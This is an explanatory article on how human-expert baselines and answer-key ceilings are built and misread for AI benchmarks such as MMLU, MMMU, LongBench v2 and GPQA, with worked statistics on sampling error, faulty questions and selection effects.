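# Human-expert baselines and ceilings on AI benchmarks

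## Human baselines and score ceilings

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an answer key, which is either a list of correct answers or a set of automatic tests. A program uses the key to mark each response right or wrong, and a model's score is usually the share of its responses marked right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track how fast the field is moving.

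A score of 80% means little by itself. Blind guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% right (the chance level), so 80% is better than guessing, but it could still be a poor score on a spelling test or an excellent one on graduate exams from thirty fields. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *STREAM (ChemBio)* about tests of dangerous knowledge, where readers can't judge the risk from a score of 60% alone. The usual remedy is a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. When those people are trained in the field being tested, their score is an expert baseline.

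Researchers in language understanding relied on human baselines well before the current chatbots, and ran into trouble with them early. On GLUE, a collection of English-language tests from 2018, programs quickly overtook people, and by 2023 the human baseline had dropped to 23rd place on the leaderboard. Many observers took results like this as superhuman performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) questions that interpretation, citing inconsistencies in how researchers had built the benchmarks.

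### Three meanings of "human level"

"Human level" can mean at least three different numbers. Suppose ten physicists take an exam of 100 questions. They average 70, and the best of them gets 85. If they discussed the questions as a group, they might reach 93. The answer key is wrong on four questions, so a solver who never makes a mistake would score 96.

A model that scores 88 on this exam outscores the typical expert and the best individual, but not the group. The typical expert's score of 70 is an expert baseline. The group's 93 is an estimate of the human ceiling, the highest score that people could reach under stated conditions, alone or together. The model could still gain eight points before reaching the answer-key ceiling of 96. A headline could accurately describe the model as either "above human experts" or "below human experts".

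The human ceiling is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody can test every person or every way of combining people's answers. In practice, a published human ceiling is the best result collected so far. Answers can be combined by majority vote or, more generously, by an any-of-k score, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k people solved it. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) reports that the organisers of SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, had to leave out most of the tasks researchers submitted because the language model BERT already did as well as a majority vote of crowdworkers. The paper also notes that the true upper bound on a task can't be measured, and that there is no reason to expect a perfect score to be possible where crowdworkers wrote the data with little checking.

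### The arithmetic

A model's percentage of baseline is its score divided by the human baseline, times 100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, uses this measure to put different benchmarks on one chart, where 105% means that the best model scored 5% higher than the human baseline.

The result depends heavily on which human score is used for h. MMMU is a benchmark of 11,500 college-level questions with images, in 30 subjects from accounting to pharmacy. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reports expert scores of 76.2% (worst), 82.6% (medium) and 88.6% (best) on the benchmark's 900 validation questions. In February 2026 the leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 88.2%, which is 116% of the worst expert score, 107% of the medium one and 99.5% of the best. Stanford HAI plots the model against the best expert score, so it appears to have nearly caught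 up with experts, even though it is comfortably above the medium score.

A model's score as a percentage of the human baseline also has a maximum that varies by benchmark. The maximum is 111% when the baseline is 90%, and 200% when the baseline is 50%. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 31% of an 80% baseline, so some researchers correct for chance before dividing.

Errors in the key lower the maximum further. If a share e of the questions has a wrong answer in the key, a perfect solver scores 1 − e. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) introduces 503 four-option questions about long documents and reports that 68 of the 70 rechecked were completely correct, so e is about 3% and the answer-key ceiling about 97%. Because the sample is small, a standard 95% interval for e runs from under 1% to almost 10%, and the ceiling could be anywhere between 90% and 99%.

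The human baseline also has sampling error. If a share p of n answers is correct, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.8, that is 4 percentage points for 100 answers and 2 for 400.

It can be hard to tell what n should count. If one physicist answers 100 questions, n is the number of questions, and the formula shows how far her score might move on another 100 of the same kind, but not how other physicists would score. If 25 physicists answer a single question, n is the number of people, and the result can't be extended to other questions. When ten physicists all answer the same 100 questions, the 1,000 answers are not independent, because a weak physicist does worse throughout and nearly everyone gets a very hard question wrong. Setting n to 1,000 would give an error of 1.4 points around the average of 70, which is too small. If the ten individual scores have a standard deviation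 of 12 points, the error from the choice of people alone is 12/√10, or 3.8 points, before any allowance for the choice of questions.

Sampling error can be large enough to matter for published claims. Human experts scored 53.7% on LongBench v2, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, which Bai and colleagues describe as surpassing the human baseline. With 503 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 4-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors of the difference, and two equally good solvers would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

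MMMU's experts were 90 college seniors, three per subject, and each answered only the 30 questions in their own subject, out of 900 in total. The best expert score, 88.6%, cannot be one student's mark, because 26 right out of 30 is 86.7% and 27 is 90%. Presumably it combines the top scorer in each subject, and the worst score, 76.2%, combines the bottom scorers. If so, luck accounts for much of the gap between them. A student with an 82.6% chance of answering each question correctly has a standard error of 6.9 points over 30 questions. On average, the best of three such students will score about 6 points above their true level, and the worst about 6 points below. Three equally able students per subject would then produce a best score near 88.5% and a worst near 77%, close to the published figures. The 88.6% therefore seems to reflect lucky results among ordinary seniors more than outstanding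 expertise, though the true effect of luck is probably somewhat smaller, because the three students faced the same questions and some of those were easy for everyone.

Errors in MMMU's answer key probably did not limit those students' scores much. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's wrong answers and attributed 2% of them to annotation errors. GPT-4V missed about 43% of the validation questions, which suggests that a little under 1% of MMMU's questions have a faulty key and that the ceiling set by the key is near 99%.

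### Where a baseline comes from

Benchmark builders get human scores in four main ways. Testing people is the most direct and the most expensive. If the questions come from a real exam, builders can use test-takers' published results and assume that their selection of questions is about as hard as the full exam. They can also ask experts to estimate how well a competent person would do. Or they can keep only questions that people have already solved, in which case a high human score partly results from the selection.

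Human baselines are often mixed or adjusted figures, and a table of results may not make this obvious. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a revision of MMMU meant to be more robust, lists estimated low, medium and high human scores for each discipline. In business, they are 77.9%, 88.4% and 89.5%.

### Choices that move the number

Benchmark builders who test people must also decide whom to test. MMMU's experts had not yet finished their degrees, and Yue and colleagues caution that an MMMU score does not correspond directly to the 90th percentile of skilled adults, the threshold in one well-known definition of "expert" AI. The LongBench v2 team picked 24 reviewers by major and year of study from a pool of 97 annotators, most of them between 20 and 26 years old, and told question writers to avoid anything that needed much professional knowledge. In LongBench v2, "expert" therefore means roughly a well-educated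 careful reader. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Either reference group is defensible, but a model could pass the baseline set by one and fall well short of the other.

Choosing a human baseline is harder when a benchmark covers many subjects. On MMMU, a model answers questions in all 30 subjects, whereas each student answered questions in only one. If each student had answered questions in every subject, the human score would presumably have been far lower. The published baseline compares one model with a group of specialists, so it is a fair test of whether the model matches specialists but a harsh test of whether it matches any individual person.

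Time matters even more on LongBench v2. The median document is 54,000 words long, which takes about three and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers could search within the files, and after 15 minutes they could answer "I don't know", which they did on 8% of the questions. Counting those answers as random guesses would raise the human score from 53.7% to 55.7%, closing half of the gap to o1-preview. The 53.7% is not an estimate of the human ceiling, because it is unknown how people would score with an afternoon per question.

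The way reviewers and question writers were paid and the way questions were selected both made high human scores unlikely. Reviewers earned 25 yuan per question, whether or not they answered correctly, although the team spot-checked for carelessness. Question writers earned a bonus of 50 yuan if at least two of three AI models failed and the reviewer could not solve the question within 10 minutes. If a reviewer answered correctly in under 3 minutes, the question went back to its writer as too easy.

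The effect shows up in the split between easy and hard questions, which is defined partly by the reviewer's own result. Humans score 100% on the 192 easy questions and 25.1%, about chance level, on the 311 hard ones. o1-preview scores 66.8% and 52.1%. It trails humans by 33 points on the easy questions and leads by 27 on the hard ones, so whether it leads overall depends on how many of each kind the builders included.

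Setting a human baseline also means choosing which tools people may use. The students who took MMMU could consult their textbooks but not the internet. The models had no textbooks to consult, but they may have been trained on the textbooks and online material that the question writers drew on, so it is unclear whether the test was easier for the students or the models.

The format of the questions can also distort comparisons between humans and models. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on Firestone's 2020 distinction between performance and competence: a person or a machine may have an ability but do badly because of how the tester set the task. Someone who has never seen the answer sheet before, for example, is at a disadvantage that a little practice would remove. The distortion is worse if humans and models get different formats. SecureBio, a biosecurity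 group, recommends a version of its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work, in which the test-taker must identify every correct option, and it tested its human experts that way. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used an easier version with a single correct option. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) note that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 44% and 35% respectively on the harder one. Comparing o3's 59% with SecureBio's human score therefore overstates o3's relative performance by 15 points.

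### What developers should disclose

Readers can account for choices like these only if the developer reports them. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives the full 15 points to developers who state the human score and explain how they obtained it, and 10 to those who state only the score.

The fullest list of requirements is in STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues drew up in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers the reports that developers publish alongside new models, and its first version deals only with chemical and biological benchmarks. Each criterion has a minimum and a level for full credit. At a minimum, a developer who uses a human baseline should state how many people took part and what their qualifications were, give their scores, and describe how much time and which resources they had. Full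 credit requires more:

- how the developer recruited the participants, including anything likely to bias the sample
- the uncertainty of the human score, and the reason for choosing that statistic
- any important difference between the human test and the AI test, for example if people answered only a random subset or only questions in their own field
- what motivated the participants, and how long they actually spent on a typical question

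These details belong in the model report, even if someone else ran the human test. Motivation matters because, as McCaslin and colleagues observe, a badly run human test produces an artificially low baseline, which in a safety report makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

A developer with no human baseline should explain why a test was infeasible or would be uninformative, and should offer some other comparison. Under the standard, for example, a panel of experts can agree, over several rounds of estimates, on what score would be worrying.

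STREAM covers what developers report about a test, not the quality of the test itself, and practice in 2025 still fell short of it. Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from that spring, which they considered among the most detailed available. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests and gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model scored above the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one of the six, the virology test, the experts took the harder format and Gemini took the easier one.

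## MMLU: an expert score estimated from exam results

For several years, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was the standard test of how much a language model knows. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exams, undergraduate course material and quizzes for readers of Oxford University Press books. About 14,000 of the questions make up the test set, with at least 100 per subject.

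The paper gives two human scores, 34.5% for crowdworkers and 89.8% for experts. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A person who knew about one answer in eight and guessed the rest would also score 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how many crowdworkers took part, which questions they answered or how much time they had.

The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9%. That is 127% of the crowdworkers' score but 49% of the expert score, so whether GPT-3 was above human level or far below it depended on the baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues used the expert score and called GPT-3 subhuman in every subject.

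### Where the 89.8% comes from

MMLU's expert score of about 89.8% is an average of estimates, and no group of experts took the test. For subjects built from real exams, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score among people who took that exam. Where they had no such figure, they made what they call an "educated guess".

The paper gives a 95th-percentile score, about 87%, only for the US medical licensing exams, which supplied the questions for the subject Professional Medicine. It does not list which of the other 56 subjects' estimates are based on exam results and which on guesses. Professional Medicine has 272 questions, about 2% of the test, so readers cannot check the estimate for the other 98%.

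Some of the other exams are easy to identify. Professional Psychology draws on practice questions for a licensing exam, and High School Psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit. Other subjects don't match any obvious exam. Moral Scenarios uses questions from the ETHICS dataset, which tests whether a model can predict widespread moral intuitions, and Miscellaneous covers topics from agriculture to pop culture. These two subjects make up 12% of the test, and it is hard to say who would count as an expert in either or what they would score.

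The guesses could easily change the expert score by a few points. For example, if they cover half of the questions and are 5 points too high on average, the score should be 87.3%.

Even where exam results exist, "expert" covers very different people. Someone at the 95th percentile of a medical licensing exam is a strong candidate for a licence, usually at the start of a career, while someone at the same percentile of an Advanced Placement exam is a strong school pupil. The 14 high-school subjects contain about a quarter of MMLU's questions. If the expert estimates for those subjects come from pupils' results, a working chemist or historian would presumably beat them.

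The average then combines these people into one imaginary test-taker who is a top candidate in medicine, law, accounting, abstract algebra and 53 other subjects. MMMU's baseline also combines specialists, but those students answered the benchmark's own questions. People who repeat the MMLU number often leave out this difference. CodeSOTA, an unofficial website that tracks benchmark records, labels the 89.8% "Specialist avg", which wrongly suggests that specialists took the test.

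The method still has advantages. It costs almost nothing. Large exams also have far more candidates than a benchmark team could recruit, so luck affects a percentile much less than it affects the scores of MMMU's three students per subject. Candidates for a licence have studied for months and have a strong reason to try, whereas a paid volunteer may not. Naming the exam and the percentile also describes the comparison group much more clearly than the word "expert" does.

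However, those candidates answered different questions. MMLU contains whatever practice material the students could find for free, which may be easier or harder than the real exams. The estimate also has no margin of error, and one would be hard to calculate because the number is partly guesswork. Testing specialists directly was probably feasible. With three specialists per subject, each answering 100 questions at two minutes a question, testing would have taken 570 hours.

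The estimated expert score might be wrong by several points. This was acceptable in 2020, when the best models scored below 50%, but became a problem once models approached 90%.

### Errors in the answer key

By then, researchers had also found that many of MMLU's questions were faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-annotate 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and released the result as MMLU-Redux. The annotators first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether the answer key gave that option. They looked for the original source of each question, but relied on their own expertise if they thought the source was wrong.

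After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error:

- 2.9% have an unclear question or unclear options
- 1.5% have more than one correct option
- 1.4% have the wrong answer in the key
- 0.6% have no correct option

The standard error of the total is only about half a percentage point because the sample is large. Most of this uncertainty comes from Professional Law, the largest subject, where 18 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty. Disagreement between annotators may matter more. Gema and colleagues had three annotators check five error-prone subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question had any error was 1.0 in Formal Logic but only 0.64 in Human Sexuality.

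Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions. In 33 of them the answer key was wrong, often on easy questions, which suggests that mistakes were made in copying the questions from the textbook. One faulty question includes the suggestion to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

The simplest estimate of MMLU's answer-key ceiling is 93.5%, the score of a solver marked wrong on every faulty question and right on the rest. This is probably too low, because a good solver can often work out what an unclear question means, and may pick the option in the key when two are correct. Skill helps much less when the key is wrong or no option is correct. Those questions make up 2.0% of the test, so a perfect solver who lost only those would score 98%. One who also lost half of the other faulty questions would score just under 96%.

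The same reasoning puts the ceiling for Virology between 43% and 63%. A virologist who was always right would therefore have scored far below the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues treated as expert level in every subject. The ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared all scored between 55% and 60% on Virology as a whole, but between 86% and 93% on its sound questions.

These errors also affect the expert baseline. Exam candidates are marked against the official answer key, while models are marked against MMLU's, which has additional errors from copying and formatting. Experts who would score 89.8% on an error-free version of MMLU would score about 84% on the actual test if they were marked wrong on every faulty question, and about 88% if they were marked wrong only on those with a wrong key or no correct option. The published baseline is therefore probably a few points higher than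 the same people would have scored on MMLU itself.

By mid-2024, leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were scoring about 88%, which was just below the published baseline but arguably enough to reach the corrected one. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the best models scored above 90%, and by then developers were moving to harder tests. The highest score listed by CodeSOTA is 92.4%, but CodeSOTA is an unofficial tracker and therefore weak evidence for an exact record.

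Stanford HAI lists MMLU among the benchmarks on which the best models meet or exceed human performance. A score of 92.4% would be 103% of the expert baseline, and even a perfect solver would reach only 104% to 109%, depending on which ceiling is right. MMLU scores therefore can't distinguish a model that is slightly better than the experts from one that is vastly better. The lead of 2.6 points is also small compared with the uncertainty in the baseline. Correcting for faulty questions makes it more likely that models are ahead, but errors in the guesses could work in either direction.

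Models that memorise the wrong answers in the key can also gain points that a perfect solver would lose. Gema and colleagues found that in Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They suggest that memorisation may be the reason, but most of the faulty questions in those two subjects have more than one correct option, so a model could often match the key without having seen it.

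### Finding faulty questions from models' answers

MMLU-Redux leaves more than 8,000 questions unchecked. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) propose using many models' answers to decide which questions people should check first.

The analysis starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, where 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one. Researchers usually summarise a model's row by its average score. If that average contains all the row's information about the model's ability, the answers must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing. It gives a model of ability θ a probability of 1/(1 + e^(z − θ)) of correctly answering a question of difficulty z. This probability rises with ability on every question, so models that get one question right should also tend to do better on all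 the others.

A wrong key can reverse this pattern. Suppose the strong models all choose the correct answer, which the key marks as wrong, while the weak models guess and match the key a quarter of the time. The weak models then outscore the strong ones on this question, so it correlates negatively with the rest of the benchmark. Truong and colleagues calculate each question's average correlation with the others and send the 50 most suspicious questions to a reviewer. The reviewer looks for ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading faults, where the scoring program rejects a correct answer because of its format.

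In one MMLU question, the answer marked correct is that a parsimonious statistical model "includes too many variables", when the term means the opposite. In another, the answer marked correct is that availability is not a classic security property, although it is one of the standard three.

A person makes the final decision on whether a question is faulty, because a sound question can also correlate negatively with the rest if it needs a different skill. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, a paper from September 2026, likewise describes the method as a way to prioritise questions for review. The method also needs a varied set of models, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

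Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 misreports the results. It says that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on MMLU's high-school mathematics to 42% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. But the axis of its chart is labeled "Precision@50", which Truong and colleagues define as the share of the 50 flagged questions that reviewers confirmed as invalid. This measures how well the flagging works and is little evidence of how many questions are invalid in the benchmark as a whole.

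The numbers on the chart don't seem to be percentages. Reviewers saw 50 questions from each benchmark, so every percentage should be even, but the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The highest precision in the paper is 84%, which is 42 out of 50. Almost certainly, the AI Index took the number of invalid questions found in each benchmark and printed it with a percent sign. The table below therefore lists the chart's figures as counts. The last column divides each count by the size of the benchmark, which gives a minimum for the real error rate, since reviewers saw only those 50 questions.

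| Benchmark | Questions | Invalid among the 50 flagged | Precision@50 | Minimum error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 271 | 2 | 4% | 0.7% |
| OpenBookQA (common sense) | 500 | 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 252 | 6 | 12% | 2.4% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 261 | 6 | 12% | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 5,693 | 9 | 18% | 0.2% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 998 | 23 | 46% | 2.3% |
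| ThaiExam (Thai-language exams) | 560 | 26 | 52% | 4.6% |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 565 | 31 | 62% | 5.5% |
| GSM8K | 997 | 42 | 84% | 4.2% |

MMLU-Redux provides a check on the row for the five other MMLU subjects (chemistry, econometrics, computer security, abstract algebra and US foreign policy). Gema and colleagues found errors in 41 of the 500 questions they sampled from these subjects, or 8%. At that rate, a random set of 50 would contain about four faulty questions, whereas the 50 that Truong and colleagues flagged contained 31. The flagging is clearly effective at finding faulty questions, so the flagged set would vastly overstate the error rate if readers took it for a random sample.

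For GSM8K, the error rate depends on what counts as an error. An earlier manual review had marked 88 of the 997 questions (almost 9%) as ambiguous or wrongly keyed, although Truong and colleagues also give about 5%. Their reviewer found another 16 invalid questions. In a separate test, people inspected the first 100 questions without any flagging and judged about 30 invalid, but some 28 of those were grading faults, such as a program that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". These faults lower the ceiling only for researchers who use that scoring program, and they can fix them without changing any questions.

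## GPQA: experts tested on the questions

Unlike MMLU, GPQA has an expert baseline from specialists who answered the benchmark's own questions. David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *GPQA*, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". Its four-option questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and Rein's team wanted them to be hard enough that a clever non-specialist with a search engine would still get most of them wrong.

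The questions form three nested sets: an extended set of 546, a main set of 448 and a Diamond set of 198. Developers usually report their models' scores on Diamond, but the best-known expert score, 65%, comes from the extended set. This mismatch causes much of the confusion about GPQA's human baselines.

### From writer to validators

Six people worked on each question. A specialist who had a PhD or was pursuing one wrote the question and an explanation of the answer. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave comments, and the writer could then revise it. A third specialist answered the revised version, as did three "non-experts", who were highly skilled people from other fields and could search the web.

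The whole GPQA dataset cost about $120,000, and pay averaged almost $100 an hour, according to an undated post by one of its makers, hosted by NYU. The post's rough budget allows two hours per question, with 30 minutes for writing it, 15 for each expert's attempt and 20 for each non-expert's. At $100 an hour, each question would cost $50 for the writer, $25 for each expert and $33 for each non-expert, and all 546 questions would cost about $109,000.

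Actual payments differed from this budget. Non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question, so their low scores were probably not due to lack of effort.

If the experts took about 15 minutes, as the budget suggests, their score shows how well specialists do when they work fairly quickly on a problem someone else wrote. That would make it an expert baseline but not a human ceiling, as on LongBench v2.

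The writer revised each question only once, before the second expert saw it, so any fault the second expert noticed stayed in. On one physics question, the first expert answered wrongly, put the mistake down to carelessness and praised the question. The second expert pointed out that the wording was wrong. The question also contained a wrong coefficient. Even so, a physicist who later contacted the team could tell which answer the writer had intended.

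### Scores on the three sets

| Set | Questions | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extended | 546 | 65% | 34% |
| Main | 448 | about 72% | about 30% |
| Diamond | 198 | about 81% | about 22% |

All three rows come from the same people's answers. Rein's team used those answers to decide which questions to keep, with a stricter filter for Diamond than for the main set, so experts score higher on the smaller sets and non-experts score lower.

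Only the extended set is free of this effect, and on it experts outscored non-experts by 31 points. The non-experts scored 34%, almost the same as crowdworkers on MMLU, although GPQA's non-experts were far better educated and could use the web.

People often cite the 65% for the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, gives it as the accuracy of PhD experts on Diamond. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives it for the 448-question main set. Sources variously give the expert score on Diamond as 65%, 69.7% or 81%.

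### Two meanings of 74%

Accounts of GPQA often add that the experts' score rises from 65% to 74% after a correction. Rein's team read the experts' responses and found that in 25% of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question's writer, the expert described making a mistake. Counting those cases as correct adds a quarter of the remaining 35%, or almost 9 percentage points, to the score.

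This 74% is the share of expert answers that either matched the key or missed it through a mistake the expert recognised afterwards. The NYU author also uses it to estimate the share of extended-set questions with an uncontroversially correct answer, and therefore as a rough ceiling for model scores on that set. The reasoning is that if an expert disagrees with the question's writer and never concedes a mistake, the question itself may be at fault.

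The two quantities could easily differ. Experts can be wrong without realising it, which makes a sound question look faulty. They can also match a faulty key, by luck or because they share the writer's misconception. Let q be the share of questions that are sound. Let s be the share of answers to sound questions that match the key or contain a recognised mistake, and f the same share for faulty questions. Then

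0.74 = qs + (1 − q)f

The value of q has to be 74% only if s = 1 and f = 0. If s = 0.9 and f = 0.25, q is 75%. If s drops to 0.8 and f stays at 0.25, q rises to 89%. The estimate depends heavily on how many of their own mistakes the experts failed to recognise, which is unknown.

*Sanity Checks* conflates the two meanings when it gives 74% as the experts' accuracy "after discounting questions the experts themselves identified as flawed in retrospect". Rein's team discounted the experts' own mistakes and kept the questions in the count.

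### The Diamond rule

A question had to meet two conditions to enter Diamond:

- at most one of the three non-experts answered it correctly
- both experts answered it correctly, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake

Summaries often leave out the exception for mistakes. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard describes the set as questions that the expert validators answered correctly, and *Sanity Checks* similarly describes it as questions that both experts got right. If that were the whole rule, the validators would have scored 100% on Diamond.

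How often the exception applied can be calculated from the validators' actual score of 81%. They score 100% on a question if both answered it correctly and 50% if only one did. If x is the share of questions that both answered correctly, x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.81, so x is 62%. Both experts therefore answered about 123 of the 198 questions correctly, and about 75 questions entered Diamond through the exception.

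The rule also fixes the any-of-two score at 100%, however able the experts were, because it admits only questions that at least one of the two experts solved. That score is therefore useless as an estimate of the human ceiling. The rule caps the non-experts' score at 33%. They scored 22%, which is below the chance level of 25%, but this doesn't mean they would have done better by guessing, because Rein's team had removed the questions on which they did well.

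### How selection raises the validators' score

Suppose two experts answer 100 equally hard questions, and each has a 65% chance of getting any one of them right. On average, both will be right on 42 questions, only one on 46, and neither on 12. If a benchmark builder keeps only the 42 that both got right, the experts score 100% on them, although they know no more than before. New experts of the same ability would average 65% on those 42 questions, because the questions are no easier than the rest and the original pair got them all right partly by luck.

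Now suppose the builder makes an exception like Diamond's and also keeps 26 of the 46 questions that only one expert got right. The set then has 68 questions, and 110 of the 136 expert answers are correct. That is 81%, the same as the validators' score on Diamond. New experts would still score 65%, so selection has raised the original pair's score by 16 points.

In practice, some questions are harder than others, so selection makes the question set easier as well as rewarding luck. Suppose two experts answer 200 questions, and each expert has a 90% chance of getting each question right in one half and a 40% chance in the other. Their average score is again 65%. On average, both will be right on 97 questions and exactly one will be right on 66. If the builder keeps all of the 97 and a random 60 of the 66, the original experts again score 81%. But about three in five of the remaining questions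 are from the easier half, so new experts of the same ability would score 71%. Selection therefore adds 16 points to the original experts' score, 6 from easier questions and 10 from luck.

The 90% and 40% figures are invented, and other mixtures also fit the experts' scores of 65% on the extended set and 81% on Diamond. In this simple model, those mixtures imply that new experts would score between 65% and about 76%. They would score about 76% if some questions were impossible to get right, perhaps because the answer key was wrong, and the rest were equally hard.

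The Diamond rule is a sensible way to build a test, because a question is more likely to be sound when two specialists can reach the writer's answer. But it is a mistake to take the validators' 81% as the score other experts would get.

### OpenAI's experts

In September 2024, OpenAI tested a different group of experts on Diamond. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI claimed that its o1 model was the first to surpass experts with PhDs on the set. The commonly cited score for those experts is 69.7%, and OpenAI put it at just under 70%, according to a press report quoted by Human Progress.

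The text of OpenAI's announcement does not state how many experts there were, what their PhDs were in, how long they had, whether they could search the web or whether they answered only questions in their own field. In STREAM, a later reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask for most of these details.

The score matches 138 correct answers out of 198, so OpenAI may have collected one answer to each Diamond question. This is weak evidence, because about one in five scores reported to a tenth of a point would match some whole number of correct answers out of 198. If OpenAI did collect one answer per question, the standard error is about 3.3 points.

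Selection alone can explain why OpenAI's experts scored 11 points below the original validators. Under the simple model, new experts exactly as able as the originals would score between 65% and 76%, and the 69.7% that OpenAI's experts scored is near the middle of that range. Formal qualifications give no reason to expect a lower score from OpenAI's group, since its members all had PhDs, while some of the original validators were still working towards one.

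Selection may not be the only cause of the gap. OpenAI's experts may have had less time, or questions further from their specialties, which could explain part of it. They may also have had advantages that hid some of the selection effect. Testing the same experts on the rest of the extended set would have helped, because their overall score could then be compared with the original experts' 65%.

OpenAI's figure is the better estimate of how an outside expert would do on Diamond, despite its missing details, because its experts' answers didn't influence which questions were in the set. The validators' 81% is much better documented but measures something less useful.

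o1 scored 77.3%, above OpenAI's experts but below the original validators, so whether it had passed expert level depends on the baseline. Its 7.6-point lead over OpenAI's experts could also be due to chance. If each expert answer covered a different question and the errors are independent, the lead is about 1.7 standard errors, and two equally good solvers would differ by at least that much about one time in twelve. Vals AI later measured o1 at 73.2%, which would roughly halve the lead.

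o1's lead also came mostly from physics, where it scored 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI's text gives no expert scores by subject, so it is unclear whether o1 beat the chemists on the chemistry questions. If the experts scored about 70% in every subject, o1 was ahead of them only in physics.

### Model scores since 2023

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond. In December 2024, OpenAI reported 87.7% for its o3 model, which was above both expert baselines, so the choice between them became less important. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 puts the best score at 93%, and OpenAI reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis ran Astra itself in two settings in October 2026 and measured 96.3% and 96.1%. The 96.3% score is 138% of the baseline from OpenAI's experts and 119% of the one from the original validators.

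Most of these scores come from the companies that made the models, but independent tests broadly support them. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared published Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models released up to 2025 and found no statistically significant differences. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it could have missed small exaggerations. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and six of those were higher than Epoch's, by about a point and a half on average. The gap is larger for o3, which Vals AI measured at 84.1%, more than 3 points below OpenAI's figure. OpenAI may have released a different version from the one it tested in 2024.

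### What scores near 96% imply about the answer key

Before models reached this level, the NYU author put the share of Diamond questions with an objectively correct answer between 74% and 100%, and guessed that it was near the top of that range. The main risk was that experts had matched a faulty answer key for the wrong reasons. If that happened only by luck, both experts would match the key on a faulty four-option question one time in 16. Even if 26% of the extended set (142 questions) was faulty, only about nine of those questions would have passed a test that required both experts to match the key, though shared misconceptions would let more through.

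High model scores make it much less likely that many questions are faulty. Astra's answers differ from the answer key on about 3.7% of Diamond, or seven questions. At most 3.7% of the questions can be faulty if Astra never matches a faulty key, and at most 7.4% if it matches half of them. For 26% of Diamond to be faulty, Astra would have to match the key on 86% of the faulty questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model that scores 95.3%, would have to match nearly as many.

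That could happen if the models had memorised the answer key, which has been public since 2023, or had learned to predict the mistakes that question writers make. The NYU author expected such predictions to contribute increasingly to progress at very high scores, and considered making them a useful skill in its own right. Still, neither explanation seems likely to account for a quarter of the test.

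A direct review of the questions also suggests a low error rate. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, check all 198 Diamond questions. They marked seven as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt about the answer. If all seven keys are wrong, the answer-key ceiling is 191 out of 198, or 96.5%, almost exactly Astra's score.

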